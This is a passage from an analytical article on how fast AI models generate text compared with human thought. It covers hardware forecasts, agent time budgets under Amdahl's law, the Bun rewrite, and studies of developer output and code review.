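| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion |

Dean puts the average AI thinking speed in 2027 at around 20 times human speed. In his summary, he forecasts a million copies running at 50 times human speed, or 500 words per second, at the end of that year. This doesn't match his table, where the last row works out to about 320 words per second for 600,000 copies.

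The hardware is an imagined inference chip with as much silicon as 60 H100s, 17.8 TB of HBM and 720 TB/s of bandwidth. Dean calculated two extremes for 1,000 of these chips and a model with ten trillion weights, which takes up 5 TB at 4 bits:

- **Many copies.** Each chip holds the whole model and the KV caches of 440 copies. Every step reads 16 TB, so each copy gets 45 tokens per second.
- **Fast copies.** Ten chips share one model and serve ten copies. Every step reads about 5.3 TB at ten times the bandwidth, so each copy gets about 1,350 tokens per second.

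The fast setting is 30 times as fast and produces about 15 times fewer tokens in total. Dean's forecast lies between the two.

The imagined chip is less exotic than it sounds, since about 33 Rubin GPUs together have the same bandwidth and a rack holds 72. Dean's forecast for real products was also roughly right. He expected a wafer with 34,000 TB/s of bandwidth and 72 GB of memory in 2027, and in August 2026 Cerebras announced one with 43,200 TB/s but still only 44 GB.

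Communication between chips is the weak point, and Dean says he assumed no bottleneck there for the fast setting. His model has 250 layers. With three all-reduces per layer, the number Davies and colleagues use, 1,350 tokens per second leaves less than 1 microsecond for each, even if reading takes no time. The fastest all-reduce that Shen and colleagues measured among four GPUs took 2.4 microseconds. At 230 tokens per second, each all-reduce can take up to 5.8 microseconds, so the speeds in the table are much more believable than the upper extreme.

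### Erdil's case against comparing clocks

Ege Erdil rejected the comparison between processor clocks and neurons in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024), arguing that nothing useful happens in one tick of a GPU's clock. He attributes the comparison to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who used it in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The times below are Erdil's figures for an A100 at 1.41 GHz, converted into ticks.

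| Operation | Time | Clock ticks |
|---|---|---|
| One tick | 0.7 nanoseconds | 1 |
| Reading from the nearest cache | 21 nanoseconds | 30 |
| Reading from the next cache | 140–250 nanoseconds | 200–350 |
| The smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | about 6,300 |
| A matrix multiplication that uses the GPU well | 100 microseconds | about 141,000 |
| Two multiplications in each of 100 layers | 20 milliseconds | about 28 million |

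At 20 milliseconds per token, the GPU produces 50 tokens per second. The fixed delay of about 4.5 microseconds explains much of the result, because it is a small part of a multiplication's time only when the multiplication lasts far longer. A neuron firing 100 times a second fires twice while the GPU produces one token, so the GPU's ten-million-fold advantage disappears.

This estimate is about 28 times slower than Steinhardt's because Erdil and Steinhardt differ on what counts as good use of a GPU. With Erdil's shortest possible multiplications, the same 200 steps would take 0.9 milliseconds, close to Steinhardt's 0.7. Commercial GPU services have since reached speeds between the two estimates. The fastest ran gpt-oss-120b at about 755 tokens per second in July 2026.

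Erdil also argued that throughput is a better measure of thinking than delay. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the same as an H100, but uses 20 watts instead of 700. A forward pass of a leading model took 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so that much computing could run the model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. He concluded that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, although they did far more in parallel.

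One reader objected that the figure for the brain describes its internal activity, while a chip's rating describes usable results. Another program might produce the same thoughts with far fewer operations. Erdil accepted that software could improve but thought the computing needed today still mattered.

### The replies on dedicated hardware

An engineer who works on inference accelerators answered that the 100 microseconds are a property of GPUs, not of neural networks. The brain runs at about 1 kHz and has a separate physical connection for every synapse. A chip could likewise have one multiplier for every weight. By the engineer's count, an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, so a model with 175 billion weights would need the silicon of about 310,000 H100s. If every multiplier did useful work on every clock cycle, the machine would run one to two million times as fast as a brain.

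Erdil replied that light is too slow for this. A brain-sized network with 10¹⁵ multipliers would cover about two square kilometres. Light can cross one kilometre only 300,000 times per second, so a clock signal that had to reach the whole machine could run at most 300 times as fast as the brain. The layers would also have to wait for one another, which would slow the network further.

The engineer would therefore divide the machine into some 10,000 chips joined by optical links, with each group of chips computing one layer and passing on the result. For a million-fold speedup, the machine would have to finish each layer in 1 to 1.6 nanoseconds. At ten clock ticks per layer, its clock would have to run at 6 to 10 GHz, faster than any ordinary processor. Erdil pointed out that delays between chips slow down each token, as a slower clock would.

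The engineer also conceded that nobody would build such a machine soon, because slower hardware shared among many users earns more from the same silicon.

Another reply was that a processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01, which leaves room to run the brain's computation much faster. But since the mid-2000s, chip designers have used extra power mostly to do more arithmetic per clock cycle, which raises throughput more than speed.

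A more modest reply was that AI would eventually do a start-up founder's work, from tax research to job advertisements, 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, except when it has to wait for others. Erdil found this too vague to be true or false. He said he would probably agree that for any task some AI system will be that much faster, but he expected the speed to come from throughput or better software.

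### What later hardware got round

Erdil overestimated how long an efficient multiplication has to take. Erdil's figure of 100 microseconds applies to a GPU that starts a separate program for each operation and needs a large batch to keep its arithmetic units busy. Groq's LP30 needs a batch of only about four users and follows a fixed schedule, and Cerebras keeps the weights beside its cores. In the independent tests described earlier, Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras took about 1,020 microseconds per token, or about 5 microseconds for each of Erdil's 200 steps. Xie and colleagues write that such SRAM machines reach speeds that accelerators with HBM can't.

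GPUs have also exceeded 50 tokens per second. TileRT avoids repeated launches by running one program for the whole answer, and speculative decoding can produce more than one token per pass.

Dedicated hardware like the engineer's now exists on a small scale. Taalas's HC1 chip has a circuit for each of its model's eight billion weights. At that density, a model with 175 billion weights would need about 22 chips instead of 310,000, because a hardwired 3-bit weight takes far less silicon than a general-purpose multiplier. The HC1's claimed speed of 17,000 tokens per second is about 2,000 times Steinhardt's figure for human thought, which is still far short of a million times. Each layer takes about 1.8 microseconds, more than a thousand times as long as the engineer's plan allows.

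Erdil's main point therefore still holds. Clock speed predicts almost nothing about how fast a model writes, because the layers still run in sequence and each one spends thousands of clock cycles waiting and moving data. His point that higher quality means lower speed also holds. He noted that GPT-4 was slower than GPT-3.5 but better at hard tasks, and that a calculator has more raw speed than either.

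The products of 2026 show the same pattern of smaller models running faster, although they run on different machines. The HC1 has a claimed speed of 17,000 tokens per second with a model of eight billion weights. Measured speeds were 3,431 tokens per second for Groq's LPX with 31 billion weights and 981 for Cerebras with a trillion. OpenAI's smaller coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, runs at over 1,200 tokens per second according to Cerebras' *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (2026), while the full GPT-5.6 Sol reaches up to 750.

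### Tokens per human hour

A speedup compares two times for the same piece of work. For a task that takes a person one hour,

speedup = 3,600 × tokens per second ÷ tokens the model needs.

The forecasts supply the AI's speed in tokens per second, but estimates of how many tokens equal an hour of human thought vary by a factor of about 35, even when they count only what goes through a person's head. Steinhardt's 500 tokens per minute make 30,000 tokens per hour. The same study's rate for thought in full sentences gives about 336,000, while Zheng and Meister's 10 bits per second give about 9,600.

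A model reasons differently from a person, so its token count has to be measured on real tasks. Suppose a model needs 100,000 tokens for a job that takes a skilled person an hour. At 50 tokens per second, it finishes in 33 minutes, 1.8 times as fast as the person. At 750 tokens per second, it finishes in a little over two minutes, 27 times as fast. The table shows how the result depends on the assumed token count.

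| Tokens for a one-hour task | At 50 tokens/s | At 430 tokens/s | At 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10 min (6×) | 1.2 min (52×) | 40 s (90×) |
| 100,000 | 33 min (1.8×) | 3.9 min (15×) | 2.2 min (27×) |
| 300,000 | 100 min (0.6×) | 12 min (5×) | 6.7 min (9×) |
| 1 million | 5.6 h (0.2×) | 39 min (1.5×) | 22 min (2.7×) |

At 50 tokens per second, a model that needs more than 180,000 tokens is slower than the person.

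Better models could raise or lower this speed advantage. If a new model solves harder problems by thinking three times as long, that cancels a threefold gain in chip speed. If it also has four times as many weights, it would run half as fast on GPUs under Erdil's square-root rule, and Steinhardt's measurements suggest a slightly larger loss. In the example, the fast model would then need 300,000 tokens at 375 per second, which takes 13 minutes, and it would be 4.5 times as fast as the person instead of 27 times.

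A program can reach human quality before it reaches human speed, as happened in chess. Erdil notes that in 1997 programs on home computers could match the best players only if given vastly more time, while Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov that year, ran on a supercomputer. Another commenter doubts that extra time would have been enough, because home computers had little memory and people searched more cleverly.

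Shorter reasoning would speed models up as much as faster chips would. *LLMs can be faster* calls models' internal monologues highly wasteful and lists ways to shorten them, such as terser phrasing, a larger vocabulary and cutting out dead ends. Further training could also teach a model to need only a few passes to reach a conclusion that used to take a long monologue.

Running several short monologues at once and keeping the best doesn't reduce the total number of tokens, but it shortens the wait, because only tokens that depend on one another have to be generated in order. If 100,000 tokens are split into five independent monologues of 20,000, the job takes under seven minutes with each monologue running at 50 tokens per second.

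The speedup also depends on the kind of work. In the earlier example, two idealised H100s read a prompt about 5,000 times as fast as a person. Even at a fifth of that speed, a model could do a task that is mostly reading a thousand times as fast as a person, but it might be no faster at one that is mostly reasoning. These comparisons apply only to tasks the model can do.

### Forecast speeds and speeds on sale

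The table compares the forecasts with 2026 products on the same scales. The third column divides each speed by 8.3 tokens per second, Steinhardt's figure for human thought, and the last column uses the illustrative 100,000 tokens per human hour.

| Forecast or product | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thinking rate | Speedup at 100,000 tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's median for 2030 | 42 | 5 | 1.5 |
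| Steinhardt, with throughput given up | about 1,040 | 125 | 38 |
| Amodei's page in 20 seconds | about 33 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Dean, early 2027 | 230 | 28 | 8 |
| Dean, late 2027 | 430 | 52 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Standard | about 54 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Fast | up to 135 | 16 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 90 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 118 | 35 |
| Gemma 4 31B on Groq 3 LPX (private test) | 3,431 | 412 | 124 |

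GPT-4 briefly reached Steinhardt's median speed forecast for 2030 early. According to a comment under *What will GPT 2030 look like*, a November 2023 version ran at about 3,000 tokens per minute, six times his figure for human speed, before settling at around 1,200, or 20 per second. Sol runs at 54 tokens per second, 2.7 times as fast after nearly three years. Ordinary service has sped up less than the chips have, which partly supports Amodei's view that larger models use up much of the speed gained from better hardware.

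Ultrafast mode also exceeds every speed in Dean's table, a year before the scenario's last quarter. But OpenAI offers it only to a small group of customers, and Dean's forecast is for 300,000 copies running at once. Together they would write 69 million tokens per second. At the earlier estimate of $120 per million output tokens for Ultrafast, that text would sell for about $700 million a day. A laboratory using its own machines would pay much less than the retail price. Nobody has yet shown such speeds at anywhere near that scale.

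## How much sooner coding agents finish when the model runs faster

A coding agent is a program that lets a language model read and edit files, run commands and use the results to decide what to do next. A faster model shortens only the model's part of the work. In measurements from 2026, that part took 40% to 98% of an agent's time, so a model ten times as fast would make the agent 1.6 to 8.5 times as fast. The gain shrinks further when the agent has to wait for a person.

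### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The model replies with a command to run the test, and the agent's software executes it and adds the error message to the conversation. The model then reads the relevant file, writes a correction and runs the test again. Each model call and the commands it leads to make up one step. The loop ends when the model replies with an answer instead of a command, and the developer reads it and types the next request.

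In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The average request involved 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls (commands and other programs the agent runs) and took 4.3 minutes, but half of all requests finished within 38 seconds. Tools took 59.8% of the time and the model 41.0%. The total exceeds 100%, presumably because the two sometimes overlap.

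The 4% of tool calls that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of total tool time. The developers were using the agents for their own research, which may involve more long-running experiments than ordinary programming does.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which computer scientists first applied to programs running on several processors, gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a job:

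speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s),

where p is the share of the original time that the part takes and s is how many times faster it becomes. If an agent spends six minutes of a ten-minute task generating text and four running tools, a tenfold faster model cuts the six minutes to 36 seconds. The task then takes 4.6 minutes, so it finishes about 2.2 times sooner. A model 100 times as fast would make it 2.5 times sooner, and so would an infinitely fast one, to within a few seconds.

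Several other papers measured how agents divide their time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) timed 144 coding tasks, including the time to start the agent and its container, the isolated environment in which its commands run. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that tools took an average of 39% of the time across three coding benchmarks. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), tools took up to 17.7% of the time on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro, while the model took 96–98% on DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark. The last two columns below apply Amdahl's law to these figures. Where a paper gives only the tools' share, the rest of the time is counted as the model's.

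| Source and workload | Model's share of time | Speedup, model 10 times as fast | Speedup, infinitely fast model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentCgroup*, including start-up | 40–45% | 1.6–1.7× | 1.7–1.8× |
| Zhu and colleagues, real requests | 41% | 1.6× | 1.7× |
| *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, coding | about 61% | 2.2× | 2.6× |
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, SWE-bench Pro | about 82% | 3.9× | 5.6× |
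| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics*, DABStep | 96–98% | 7.4–8.5× | 25–50× |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each paper counts. In *AgentCgroup*, start-up took 31–48% of the time. Excluding start-up, tools took 20% of the time with one model and 35% with another, so running the models ten times faster would let the agent finish 3.6 and 2.4 times sooner, respectively. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), which covers research and document-search agents as well as coding agents, concludes that parts other than the model frequently account for most of the delay.

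The model's share of the task time also depends on how fast the model already runs. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025) ran Toolformer, a language model that calls outside tools, on two systems. The better GPU cut the model's share from 88% to 77%. If the other work took equally long on both systems, a task that took 100 seconds on the slower one took 52 seconds on the faster one, and the model ran 2.2 times as fast. A further tenfold gain in model speed would make the whole task 3.3 times as fast on the faster system, compared with 4.8 times for a tenfold gain on the slower one.

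Cerebras reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's Ultrafast mode, which runs up to 14 times as fast as Standard, sped up whole tasks 5.6 to 6.9 times. The model must therefore have taken up at least 88–92% of the original time, so little time was spent waiting for tools.

### Waiting before the first token, and for people

Even the model's share of the time doesn't shrink in proportion to decode speed, because it includes the wait before the first token. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this wait is 3.1 seconds per step for Codex. An average step then writes 415 tokens, which takes 6.8 seconds at the median decode speed of 61 tokens per second. Decoding ten times as fast would cut the model's part of the step from 9.9 seconds to 3.8, a 2.6-fold reduction. If this holds for all requests in the logs, the average request would finish only about 1.3 times as fast, instead of 1.6.

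OpenAI's earlier flagship models ran at roughly 65 tokens per second. Its target for GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model on Cerebras hardware, was more than 1,000. At that speed, OpenAI found, its own interface for handling requests became the bottleneck. Engineers replaced the separate connection for every model call with one that stays open, and made other changes. Together these cut the overhead of each round trip by 80% and the time to first token by half. OpenAI reported that delays in agent workflows fell by up to 40% (InfoQ, 2026).

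People add much longer waits. In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, agents spent 92% of session time waiting for their users, often because someone had left a session open for hours or days. When the researchers capped each pause at an hour, people still accounted for 64% of the time, tools for 21% and the model for 14.5%. A model ten times faster would shorten such a session by 13%. These figures overstate how much waiting for people limits the benefit of a faster model, because a developer can do other work during a pause or direct several agents at once.

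### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using about 50 agent workflows to translate Bun, a popular toolkit for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

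Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude. Up to 64 agents worked at once. One agent wrote each piece of code, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code took about two days and fixing compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into making the program start and pass its tests. Platforms that had passed sometimes failed in later runs. Sumner merged the code on 14 May, after all six platforms passed in the same run.

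The agents wrote 690 million tokens, which suggests how much of the pace came from running them in parallel. One agent writing at 47 tokens per second, the median that Zhu and colleagues measured for Claude, would have needed about 170 days. One writing at Ultrafast's top speed of 750 tokens per second could have finished in just under 11 days, but it would still have had to wait for compilers and tests.

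If all 64 agents had worked for the full 11 days, each would have averaged only 11 tokens per second. At the median speed, that means generating text about a quarter of the time, so a model ten times faster would have cut the 11 days to between eight and nine. The real figure could differ, because Sumner may not have kept all 64 busy throughout. Some of the delay came from the computer. He had forgotten to raise its limit on disk operations, and a single slow file search could freeze all reading and writing for minutes.

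Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Nobody tested that estimate, and he says the team would never have done the job by hand. The agents' tokens cost around $165,000 at list prices. Bun was an unusually suitable project, because the old code specified exactly what the new code should do and more than a million automatic checks could confirm that it did. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, which the team fixed. When Sumner wrote his account on 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the new version was available only as a preview, although Claude Code had been using the Rust code since June.

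Other ports have gone quickly too. Anthropic reports that individual developers there ported ten packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines, within a month.

### From code to finished software

Studies of ordinary developers find much smaller gains. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally check before it is added to the main version.

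Developers started using AI tools at different times, so the researchers could compare each developer's change in output after starting with that of colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. This removes trends that affected everyone. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers' more conservative estimate of the increase due to AI is 46%. About 12 percentage points of that came when a developer started using the tools, and the rest came as the developer used them more.

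The study can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice. Several strong models came out while the company's use of AI was rising steeply, and when the researchers tested an invented release date, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The logs also don't show which model a developer used, so they can't be used to measure the effect of speed. Generating more text did have diminishing returns. Spending per developer on Claude Code rose about 20-fold between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

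Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would contain few hidden AI users. The table shows developers' activity after they had adopted every kind of tool, relative to the comparison group.

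| Measure of output | Multiple of comparison group |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

The researchers explain the decline with a model in which code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this means:

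output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

If effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, which is practically the maximum. Amdahl's law, which adds up the time each stage takes, has the same form with exponents of −1, and with equal weights it lets output at most double. The estimate therefore implies a tighter bottleneck than Amdahl's law does.

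Demirer and colleagues come closest to separating the sources of the gains. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the rise to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. Unattended agents, which a developer can run in parallel, therefore raised commits by about 17% among developers who already had the other tools. The effects also followed the timing of major model releases, which suggests that better models mattered, but Demirer and colleagues did not measure generation speed.

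In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose to varying degrees from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data exclude software that companies build for their own use.

### Human review

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests labelled as AI-written also took about 20% longer from first human review to completion than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

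A faster model would make the queue of changes waiting for review grow faster. If writing a change takes one hour and waiting for its review takes five, a model that runs ten times faster cuts the total from six hours to 5.1. The saving would be smaller if the extra changes lengthened the wait.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations and found a similar pattern. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the results by contributor removes this gap, so a few very active contributors may explain it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, fell below 30%, but it had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use.

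### Ways around the limit

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to people working with AI, but also cites Gustafson's law, under which faster machines do more work in the same time. An agent could use a tenfold faster model to try ten solutions instead of one. If each had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would rise from 30% to 97%. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, which reduces the gain, and the agent needs tests good enough to recognise a correct solution. Ten agents running in parallel at ordinary speed could also make ten attempts, but a single fast agent can learn from each failure before trying again.

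Developers can also speed up the tools. In the logs from Zhu and colleagues, a model that runs ten times as fast speeds up requests by a factor of 1.6, or by a factor of 3 if the tools also run twice as fast. Many test suites are easy to split across machines. For example, Bun's team divided its Linux tests into 60 parts.

*Executing as You Generate* (2026) describes a way to start running code while the model is still writing it. If a script takes 10 seconds to write and 6 to run, overlapping the two can cut the wait from 16 seconds to little more than 10. The overlap saves less time as models write faster. If the model writes the same script in 1 second, the wait without overlap is 7 seconds, and overlapping can save at most 1.

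Some work involves neither slow tools nor a person. The DABStep tasks come close, and so does a port like Bun's, where tests and other agents did most of the checking. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers more generally. It reports that the best agents solved more than 70% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified by late 2025, up from about 1.7% for GPT-4 on an earlier version of the test.

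The company data give this view some support, since the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise as human review declined. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses other defects and code that becomes hard to maintain. SWE-bench also tests whether an agent's own correction passes a project's tests, not whether the agent can notice a fault in a change that already passes them.
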